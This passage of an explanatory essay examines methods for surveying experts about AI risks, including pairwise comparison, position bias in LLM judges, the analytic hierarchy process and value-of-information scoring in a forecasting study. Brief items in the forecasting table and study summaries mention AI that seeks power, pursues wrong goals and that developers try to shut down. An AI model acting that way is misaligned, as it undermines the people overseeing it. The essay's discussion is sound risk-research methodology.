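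A broad category causes the opposite problem, because experts can picture different things under the same name. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their groupings may have hidden important distinctions within the 24 categories. A pairwise survey that used the same categories would have the same problem.

### The order on the screen

Some judges favour whichever option they see first. The clearest recent evidence concerns language models that judge other models' answers. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, that chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same two answers in both orders. Position also changed a ranking of chatbots on a test called MT-Bench. The older model claude-v1 ranked first until the researchers accounted for position, which put GPT-4 first, as in human votes.

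Human risk experts probably have a much weaker habit of this kind, but even a minority could distort the scores. Suppose 40 of the 60 experts judge carefully and choose a cyberattack over prosocial decline by 30 to 10, or odds of 3 to 1. The other 20 always pick whatever comes first. If every survey lists the cyberattack first, the result is 50 to 10, or odds of 5 to 1. If half the surveys list it second, the 20 careless experts divide evenly and the result is 40 to 20, or odds of 2 to 1, which is lower than the careful experts' odds.

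Randomising the order within each pair prevents one risk from getting an unfair advantage, but it pulls the scores closer together. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in AI judges. They calculate that if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, averaging over both orders makes it look only about 36% as sensitive to differences in quality as it really is. They correct for this by recording which option came first and separately estimating each judge's preference for the first option. A survey of experts could do the same with almost no extra work if each expert compares enough pairs.

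### Cycles and ties

An expert's answers form a cycle if she ranks a cyberattack above institutional failure, institutional failure above prosocial decline, and prosocial decline above a cyberattack. She may have been careless, or she may have judged each pair by a different standard, such as deaths in the first, how hard the damage is to reverse in the second, and how many people it affects in the third. Slow harms are prone to this inconsistency because there is no agreed unit for measuring them.

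A panel can also produce a cycle when every member is perfectly consistent:

| Experts | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cyberattack | Institutional failure | Prosocial decline |
| 20 | Institutional failure | Prosocial decline | Cyberattack |
| 20 | Prosocial decline | Cyberattack | Institutional failure |

Cyberattack beats institutional failure 40–20, institutional failure beats prosocial decline 40–20, and prosocial decline beats cyberattack 40–20. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle, so it gives all three risks the same score and predicts a 30–30 split for every pair. A reader who saw only the scores would think the experts had no strong views. Mazzuchi and colleagues describe a statistical test of whether the model fits the answers, and the model would fail it badly here.

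Yamasaki's version counts a tie as half a win for each risk, so 60 experts who all call two risks equal produce the same result as 30 who choose one and 30 who choose the other. Organisers can show the difference by publishing the number of ties next to the scores. If they forbid ties instead, experts who see no difference between the risks have to guess, and the habit of picking the first option can affect the scores more.

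### The number of pairs

A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. At 15 seconds each, an expert would need 69 minutes to compare all 276 pairs from the MIT repository. If 60 experts answered 30 pairs each, they would give 1,800 answers, or between six and seven per pair. The model pools these answers, using a risk's results against all the others to help estimate its score. But a 4–3 split on a single pair is weak evidence about how those two risks compare.

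Choosing the pairs carefully can save work. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgements of 100 items, which make 4,950 pairs. With roughly 550 comparisons, a tournament that kept matching items with similar running scores recovered the true values better than random pairing did, because comparing items with very different values adds little information. Such a tournament has to run in rounds, with a person or software analysing the answers before choosing the next pairs. The simulation also assumed that each item had one true value, which experts dispute when they compare harm to courts with harm to kindness.

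The pairs also have to connect the whole list. Suppose security experts compare only different cyberattacks, and sociologists compare only different slow harms. Each group produces its own scores, but the two sets can't be compared. Yamasaki gives the mathematical condition that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. Otherwise some scores are infinite or impossible to compare. Letting experts judge only the risks they know best, as the Delphi study did for severity, may therefore cause this problem unless enough of them know both kinds.

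Best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, collects comparisons faster than asking about one pair at a time. *UXR Point of View on Product Feature Prioritization*, a 2025 paper on product research, describes how respondents choose the best and worst items from each of several small sets. For AI risks, they would choose the most and least worrying. If a set contains four risks, those two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the two unchosen risks uncompared. An expert who saw 18 such sets would give 90 comparisons from 36 choices and could see each of the 24 risks three times. The scores are still relative, though, and an expert who thinks all four risks in a set are trivial must name one as the most worrying.

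### Aircraft wires

Mazzuchi and colleagues used the method in more favourable conditions, to estimate how often wires would fail in different parts of an aircraft. Thirteen factors mattered, including vibration, heat, insulation type and exposure to corrosive fluid. These made 995,328 possible combinations, and failure records covered far too few of them.

The team held a one-day workshop where 14 wiring experts compared all 105 pairs of 15 sample environments, judging in which of the two a wire would fail sooner. They did this once for short circuits and again for broken conductors. The organisers had chosen environments that differed in as few ways as possible, and the forms had shading to mark the differences within each pair. The team could use the resulting scores to estimate how much each factor contributed, then calculate a relative failure rate for combinations that nobody had compared.

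The team also checked each expert for cycles. Fifteen environments make 455 groups of three, and someone answering by coin toss would produce cycles in about a quarter of them, or roughly 114. Three experts had so many cycles that the team couldn't rule out random answers on either type of failure, and another two failed this test only on broken conductors. That left 11 experts for short circuits and nine for broken conductors.

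More than a third of the panel therefore dropped out of one analysis, even though they were specialists answering questions about wires. Experts comparing a cyberattack with a loss of kindness might do worse, since the two have almost nothing in common. Excluding them would also be riskier, because a sociologist with many cycles may be taking several kinds of harm seriously, whereas a wiring expert with many cycles has probably lost concentration. Liu and colleagues give another reason to be careful about exclusions. In three of their four datasets, accounting for position changed which AI judges looked least sensitive, and so which ones an organiser might drop.

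The US Federal Aviation Administration drew on the workshop when it developed its risk assessment tool for aircraft wiring. Szwed and van Dorp (2002) applied the same idea to ships in *A Bayesian Model for Rare Event Risk Assessment Using Expert Judgment*, asking experts to compare pairs of accident scenarios for the largest passenger ferry system in the United States. They combined the experts' answers with what managers already knew about the system, and the results compared well with earlier analyses.

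### Attempts with AI

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) made an early attempt to have experts rank possible AI futures. They posted the paper in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and revised it a year later. According to *AI Alternative Futures*, the call for participants, people ranked the separate elements of a scenario rather than complete scenarios. These elements included how fast AI advances, how many developers have it and how well governments cooperate. The researchers could then combine the rankings into scenarios that nobody had written in advance.

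One question compared misuse and accidents with structural risks, such as the gradual erosion of people's values and control over decisions, which is close to asking whether slow harms are worse than sudden ones. But participants rated each option on a five-step scale, from greatly increasing stability and security to greatly decreasing them, so they rated and ranked the risks without making true pairwise comparisons. The instructions also told them to consider how widespread, unsolved and dangerous each problem was. A participant could therefore rank structural risk worst because they thought it would be terrible or because they thought nobody was working on it.

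Kilian and colleagues reported greater uncertainty about a scenario with a single powerful AI agent, more confidence in one with many agents, and growing concern about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or seek influence. In a comment on the project, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said he had learned a lot about what not to do. The survey is best treated as a historical record of expert opinion and a warning about survey instructions.

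The closest recent study used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge how many times more important one item is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an expert considers a cyberattack three times as important as institutional failure, and institutional failure twice as important as prosocial decline. To be consistent, she should rate the cyberattack six times as important as prosocial decline, which gives weights of 67%, 22% and 11%. If she instead rates it only twice as important, the compromise weights are about 55%, 26% and 19%. The method also includes a consistency ratio, which in this case is slightly above the usual limit of 0.10.

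This method gets more information from each expert than a Bradley–Terry survey does, because one person's answers are enough to produce weights. But it brings back a problem that comparing risks in pairs was supposed to avoid, since two experts who see the same difference between risks may describe it as "five times" and "three times".

*Evaluating the Societal Impact of AI* (2025) applied the process to six challenges, which make 15 pairs. Between August and November 2024, 44 academics from the author's email list returned the questionnaire. The analysis excluded six for inconsistency, leaving 38. Privacy and security ranked first and ethics second, together receiving 48.5% of the weight. Governance received 17.1%, economic disruption 16.6%, social and cultural resistance to AI 9.3%, and limits on resources and infrastructure 8.5%.

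According to the paper's summary, resistance to AI ranked last, but in these figures limits on resources ranked last. None of the six challenges is a decline in cooperation or the failure of an institution. "Social and cultural resistance" mostly means that people distrust AI and obstruct its use, which some experts would count as a defence against slow harms.

The study also shows the practical difficulties. Its instructions scored "strongly more important" as 5 in one example and 7 in another. Fourteen of the 38 remaining academics had consistency ratios above the limit of 0.10, including two at about 0.26. By contrast, *Privacy Protection in AI Transformation Environments*, a narrower study of 23 security experts, excluded someone with a ratio of 0.159. The most consistent academic, with a ratio of zero, had entered 1 in every cell, arguing that any problem left unmanaged could become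 critical and so all six were equally important. This position is reasonable, but a consistency check can't distinguish it from a refusal to answer.

Four AI systems, including ChatGPT, filled in the same questionnaire. They gave 67% of the weight to privacy and economic disruption and put governance last, while the academics put it third. ChatGPT had helped to supply the original list of challenges that it was judging.

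### Anchors and absolute scales

Relative scores can become absolute ones if the list includes an anchor, an item whose true value is known. The wiring team planned for this by including one environment whose past failures were well documented. In an invented example, that environment has a score of 2 and its wires failed 12 times in 600,000 hours, or twice per 100,000 hours. Each point then stands for one failure per 100,000 hours, so an environment with a score of 3 should have three failures per 100,000 hours.

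If two wires each fail at a constant rate, the chance that the first fails before the second is the first wire's rate divided by the sum of both rates. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with failure rates in place of scores. The conversion depends on this equivalence, so the team asked which environment would cause a failure *sooner*, not which was worse.

Someone could try the same with the three societal risks by asking 60 experts which will happen first. If the scores were again 3, 2 and 1, and records showed that cyberattacks of the relevant size had a 6% chance of happening each year, the other two harms would have chances of about 4% and 2% a year. Over ten years, the three chances would be roughly 46%, 34% and 18%.

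These figures would look precise, but they'd rest on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the yearly chance stays constant, which suits a cyberattack much better than a decline that builds up over decades. The other is that the experts' votes match the real odds. Suppose all 60 experts know there is a 60% chance of the cyberattack coming first. They will all sensibly choose it, and the 60–0 result will suggest near certainty. The votes match the odds only if the experts' answers vary in just the right way.

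Using two anchors gives a partial check. Suppose two events on the list have known chances of 1% and 10%, and they score 1 and 3. The real ratio is 10 to 1, but the ratio of the scores is only 3 to 1. If institutional failure scores 2, the lower anchor alone would imply a chance of 2%, and the upper anchor alone 6.7%. A curve through both gives about 4.3%. More anchors would show whether any simple curve fits.

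No such records exist for the severity of slow harms, because nobody knows how much harm results when people in a society help each other less. Organisers could still include past events as reference points, such as the six-hour blackout in Ukraine or the 10% fall in returned letters that Hampton measured in the United States. Readers would learn whether experts consider a projected decline better or worse than a past event. They still wouldn't have a figure in deaths or dollars, but they would learn more from a ranking that placed institutional failure far above the blackout than from a score of 2.

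## Why some risks tell little when compared

A panel has limited time, so organisers may want to drop risks that draw predictable or confused answers. No published pairwise comparison of AI risks appears to have left out prosocial decline or institutional failure, or given them less weight, for this reason. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) came closest. This forecasting study scored questions by how much their answers would change people's beliefs about human extinction, and a question about prosocial behaviour and failing institutions scored near the bottom. But nobody in the study chose between pairs of risks, and a low score did not mean a decline was unlikely or mild.

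A comparison can yield little for several reasons, and most of them can be fixed without dropping the risk.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Suppose 60 experts compare human extinction with a modest fall in helping, and 57 say extinction is worse. Their answers make clear which risk they consider worse, but leave uncertain how much worse. If one of the three dissenters had agreed with the majority, the odds would have risen from 19 to 1 to 29 to 1. When experts split 30–30 on a pair, one changed answer moves the odds only from even to about 1.07 to 1.

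*Ideation Arena* (2026), in which experts compare research ideas written by language models, uses a form of the Bradley–Terry model that makes this easy to calculate. If d is the difference between two scores on the logarithmic scale, the chance p of choosing the first item is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A small increase in d raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. The variance of a single answer, which measures how much chance affects it, is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define the information in one answer as the square of the rate at which p changes with d, divided by the variance, so it also equals p(1 − p).

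| Expected split | Information per answer, p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match 60 from an even pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.25 | 60 |
| 75–25 | 0.1875 | 80 |
| 90–10 | 0.09 | 167 |
| 95–5 | 0.0475 | 316 |
| 99–1 | 0.0099 | 1,516 |

Measuring the gap d equally precisely therefore takes about five times as many answers for a pair split 95–5 as for an evenly split pair. With 60 answers per pair, the standard error of d is about 0.59 for the 95–5 pair and 0.26 for the even pair.

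The same risk can appear in both lopsided and close comparisons. Almost all experts would rank a modest fall in helping below extinction, but they might split evenly when comparing it with a fall in volunteering. An organiser who dropped the risk after seeing only the first result would also lose the second, more useful comparison.

### When an even split means confusion

The formula assigns the most information to an even split, but it assumes that everyone answered the same question. Suppose 60 experts compare institutional failure with a week-long national blackout. Half of them take "institutional failure" to mean slow courts, and 27 of these 30 say the blackout is worse. The other half take it to mean courts that always obey the government, and 27 of them say institutional failure is worse. The result is an even 30–30 split, although nearly everyone had a clear opinion.

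Even with 6,000 experts, the result would be 50–50, and the narrow confidence interval would make it look like strong evidence that the two risks are equally bad. Organisers could find the confusion by asking each expert to describe in one sentence what they pictured.

An even result can also combine different reasons for not choosing a side. *Ideation Arena* let experts answer "Tie" or "Both Bad", and its main ranking counted either answer as half a win for each side. It also analyzed "Both Bad" separately. A risk survey could similarly record "equally bad" and "too vague to compare" as separate answers.

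### Overlap, dates and missing outcomes

Institutional failure can be a cause or a result of the risk it is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but notes that these categories can overlap.

When one risk makes another more likely, which of the two an expert ranks as worse can depend on whether she counts indirect harm. Suppose she gives a major cyberattack 50 points of harm and institutional failure 30. She also thinks institutional failure would raise the chance of such an attack by 50 percentage points, because nobody would maintain the defences. The attack is worse if she counts only direct harm. But if she adds half of the attack's harm, 25 points, to institutional failure, then institutional failure is worse, by 55 to 50.

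Leaving out the time frame can have the same effect. Suppose a cyberattack has a 4% chance of happening each year, which comes to 18% over five years and 56% over 20. Suppose also that a serious decline in cooperation has a 1% chance of happening within five years and a 70% chance within 20. An expert asked which is more likely would choose the attack if she were thinking of the next five years and the decline if she were thinking of the next 20.

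Some comparisons will also never have an outcome that shows who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about major AI-driven harm by 2050 has a deadline and a threshold, so forecasts can be checked against what happens. But failing courts and a blackout could both happen and experts could still disagree about which was worse, so organisers couldn't find out whose judgement deserves more weight. Severity ratings of sudden events have the same problem, but forecasters can at least check whether a blackout happened.

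### How to measure the value of information

A question's value of information is how much its answer would be expected to change a belief. McCaslin and colleagues measured it against one outcome, U, which is whether AI would help cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

For each question, a forecaster estimated the chance that the event would happen, P(c), and the chance of extinction if it did, P(U|c). Together with the forecaster's overall estimate, P(U), these give the chance of extinction if the event does *not* happen:

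P(U|not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U|c)] / [1 − P(c)]

The researchers then measured how far each possible answer would move the forecaster from the original estimate. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a move from probability p to probability q, it is

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The value of information is the average of the two moves, weighted by how likely each answer is. A forecaster who is already almost certain can't learn much, so the researchers expressed this value as a percentage of the most that forecaster could learn. That maximum is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen.

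Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill a million people by 2050. If it does, she would raise her estimate of extinction to 30%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 5%. These changes correspond to 0.222 and 0.024 bits, so the value of information is (0.2 × 0.222) + (0.8 × 0.024) = 0.064 bits. That is about 13.6% of the maximum, which is 0.469 bits.

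The table compares this question with one about a social decline:

| | A million deaths | Social decline | The same social decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Extinction | Extinction | Most of the world's courts fail |
| Chance of the outcome | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of the outcome if the event happens | 30% | 11% | 40% |
| Chance of the outcome if it doesn't | 5% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
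| **Share of maximum information** | **13.6%** | **0.1%** | **16.8%** |

The social decline is twice as likely as the million deaths, but it scores less than a hundredth as much because it hardly changes her estimate of how likely extinction is. The same decline becomes the most informative event in the table when she is predicting whether courts will fail.

### From 24 interviews to one question about society

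A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make a final outcome more or less likely. To build one, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the probability of extinction, and offered $1,000 to people whose interviews led to the best questions. They turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

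Slow harms were at a disadvantage from the start because interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events. The researchers think their interview technique may have encouraged this. The team also never finished writing questions for some suggestions, including a slow harm, a world at the mercy of authoritarian states or a few powerful corporations, but also a new weapon with huge destructive capacity.

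One expert did suggest a slow harm, in which the most talented people turn to extractive work and socially beneficial institutions collapse. In the finished question, the answer would be "yes" if at least one of these things happened by 2050:

- The richest 1% of Americans gave at least 40% less to charity, as a share of their income or wealth, than in 2022.
- The United States or the European Union dropped at least 10 points on an index of perceived corruption.
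- The share of countries that are autocracies, or of people living in them, rose by at least 40%.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions to help narrow them down. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. The social question was in the bottom half for both groups, but the team kept it as a random pick to check whether this quick filter worked.

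The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 concerned experts each answered some of them. Five of the results were:

| Question | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: share of maximum information | Experts: chance | Experts: share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, housing or jobs by 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
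| Developers try to shut down a costly AI that has sought power by 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| No advanced AI that experts trust to be aligned exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| Less prosocial behaviour or failing institutions by 2050 | 31% | 0.26% | 43% | 0.25% |
| AI independently buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

The experts thought the social decline fairly likely, but on average it would have lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction by about a tenth. The superforecasters' average estimate would not have changed. McCaslin and colleagues don't explain these answers. One likely reason is that the question doesn't mention AI, and corruption could rise without it. Some experts may also have thought that badly run countries would develop AI more slowly.

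Harm to institutions can score well when the question ties it to AI. For both groups, the question about AI shutting people out was the most informative of those with a 2030 deadline. Among superforecasters, this was mostly due to one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Half of this person's total estimated extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005, half of 0.001). The question scored 25% of the maximum for this forecaster and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

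The most informative questions were about events that had a reasonable chance of happening and would change beliefs a lot. Superforecasters tended to favor questions about concrete harms, while experts preferred questions about AI capabilities and alignment. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

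None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and only six experts rated the social question. The quick filter was also unreliable. A question about AI buying goods, the other one picked at random from the filter's bottom half, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. Superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores were almost uncorrelated for the 2030 questions (0.03), though strongly correlated for the later ones (0.99). An organiser who permanently dropped slow harms after a quick screening could easily lose some that would have proved informative in a full survey.

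### An uninformative risk can still matter

A broken leg hardly changes a doctor's estimate of a patient's cancer risk, but it still needs treatment. Similarly, a decline in cooperation could make billions of lives worse without changing the risk of extinction. A value-of-information score can help experts decide what to ask next, but it can't show which harm deserves more money or attention.

Leaving slow harms out of a ranking makes sudden events look more important. Suppose a panel's comparisons give these scores:

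| Risk | Score | Share of total | Share without the slow harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 6 | 30% | 55% |
| Institutional failure | 5 | 25% | – |
| Cyberattack | 4 | 20% | 36% |
| Loss of shared reality | 3 | 15% | – |
| Prosocial decline | 1 | 5% | – |
| Blackout | 1 | 5% | 9% |

If a government divided its budget by these shares, slow harms would get 45% of the money on the full list and nothing on the short one. The short list wouldn't look wrong, because a pandemic would still score 1.5 times as much as a cyberattack. (Shares like these are a poor basis for a budget anyway, but they are easy to misuse in this way.)

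Britain lists acute and longer-term risks separately. According to *Climate Change*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Jarvis (2025), the National Risk Register covers "acute" risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur within two to five years. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 longer-term risks, including societal ones. Keeping a separate list is better than leaving these risks out, and it makes sense because an ambulance service can prepare for a pandemic but can't do much about declining trust. However, someone who reads only the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) will find a likelihood of 5–25% for a pandemic and have to look elsewhere for slow harms.

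The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also specifies only a few systemic risks. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), its negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give other kinds equal attention. The July 2025 code acknowledges risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but the four systemic risks it specifies are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could damage trust, but the list doesn't include the weakening of courts or a loss of everyday helpfulness.

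If organisers can't compare a risk fairly, they can publish it separately with an explanation, as Saeri and colleagues did with AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues also note that their focus on people and institutions probably led them to undercount risks to animals.

### Remedies and their costs

A more precise definition reduces confusion but may leave out much of the original harm. Under the three conditions in *Conditional Trees*, neighbours could stop helping one another and the answer would still not be "yes", as long as rich Americans kept giving to charity. Part of one condition was impossible to meet. By the V-Dem Institute's count, about 72% of the world's people already lived in autocracies in 2022, so that share can't rise by 40%, though the share of countries that are autocracies still could.

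Measurable indicators let people check a forecast later. For prosocial decline, organisers could ask whether the return rate of lost letters in 20 named cities will be at least 20% lower in 2036 than in 2026. Someone would have to pay for thousands of letters in both years, and the result would still not show whether AI caused any fall.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how much language models add to a risk by splitting the risk into several parameters and pairing each with an indicator of what AI models can do. Experts then estimate each parameter at different levels of its indicator, giving a best guess and a range. To reduce overconfidence, they investigate and discuss before answering. For failing courts, experts might similarly be asked how many cases go wrong at different levels of reliance on AI. That question is easier to answer than "Will AI destroy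 the courts?", but experts would have to answer perhaps a dozen questions that specific to cover the same risk.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes expert elicitation as often costly and slow, and notes a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the area at risk. Some participants wanted to test language models as substitutes for experts. But researchers had validated one such method, AutoElicit, on structured tasks such as clinical classification, and questions about AI risk may be much more ambiguous.

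Fixing the time horizon takes little effort if organisers choose one year. Asking about 2031, 2036 and 2046 would show how the ranking changes, but the 276 pairs from the MIT repository would become 828 comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, then let interviewees choose their own because the dates didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly. Letting them choose made the interviews more useful but the answers harder to compare.

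A tournament like the one described earlier would avoid most lopsided pairs. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which applies pairwise comparison to bias in texts, calls the choice of pairs matchmaking. Matchmaking can also link two very unequal risks by comparing each with a third that lies between them. Measuring a 99–1 gap as precisely as 60 answers measure an even pair takes about 1,516 answers if the two risks are compared directly, but only about 723 if they are compared through a third risk exactly halfway between them. For a 95–5 gap, the indirect comparison takes more answers, about 395 instead of 316.

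Automatically choosing which risks to compare can make the problem of ambiguous definitions worse. Software that favours evenly split pairs will repeatedly select a pair that splits 50–50 because experts interpret it differently, taking up their time with the least meaningful comparison. Organisers should therefore test the definitions before automating the choice of pairs.

Overlap is easier to handle when experts compare stages of one causal chain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends mapping risks step by step, because most accounts of AI catastrophe don't explain how today's systems would lead to it. In the imaginary benefits office, staff might first lose the ability to recognise bad decisions, then stop meeting to discuss them, and finally become unable to change an unfair rule. Experts could say which stage would be hardest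 to reverse. Since the order is fixed, they wouldn't have to decide whether to count each stage as a cause or a result.

The panel can't tell from these comparisons whether the office's decline is worse than a cyberattack, and it has to accept the chain before it can compare the stages. Estimating how several events combine also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about every combination of four events, which made 16 scenarios, and ten events would make 1,024.
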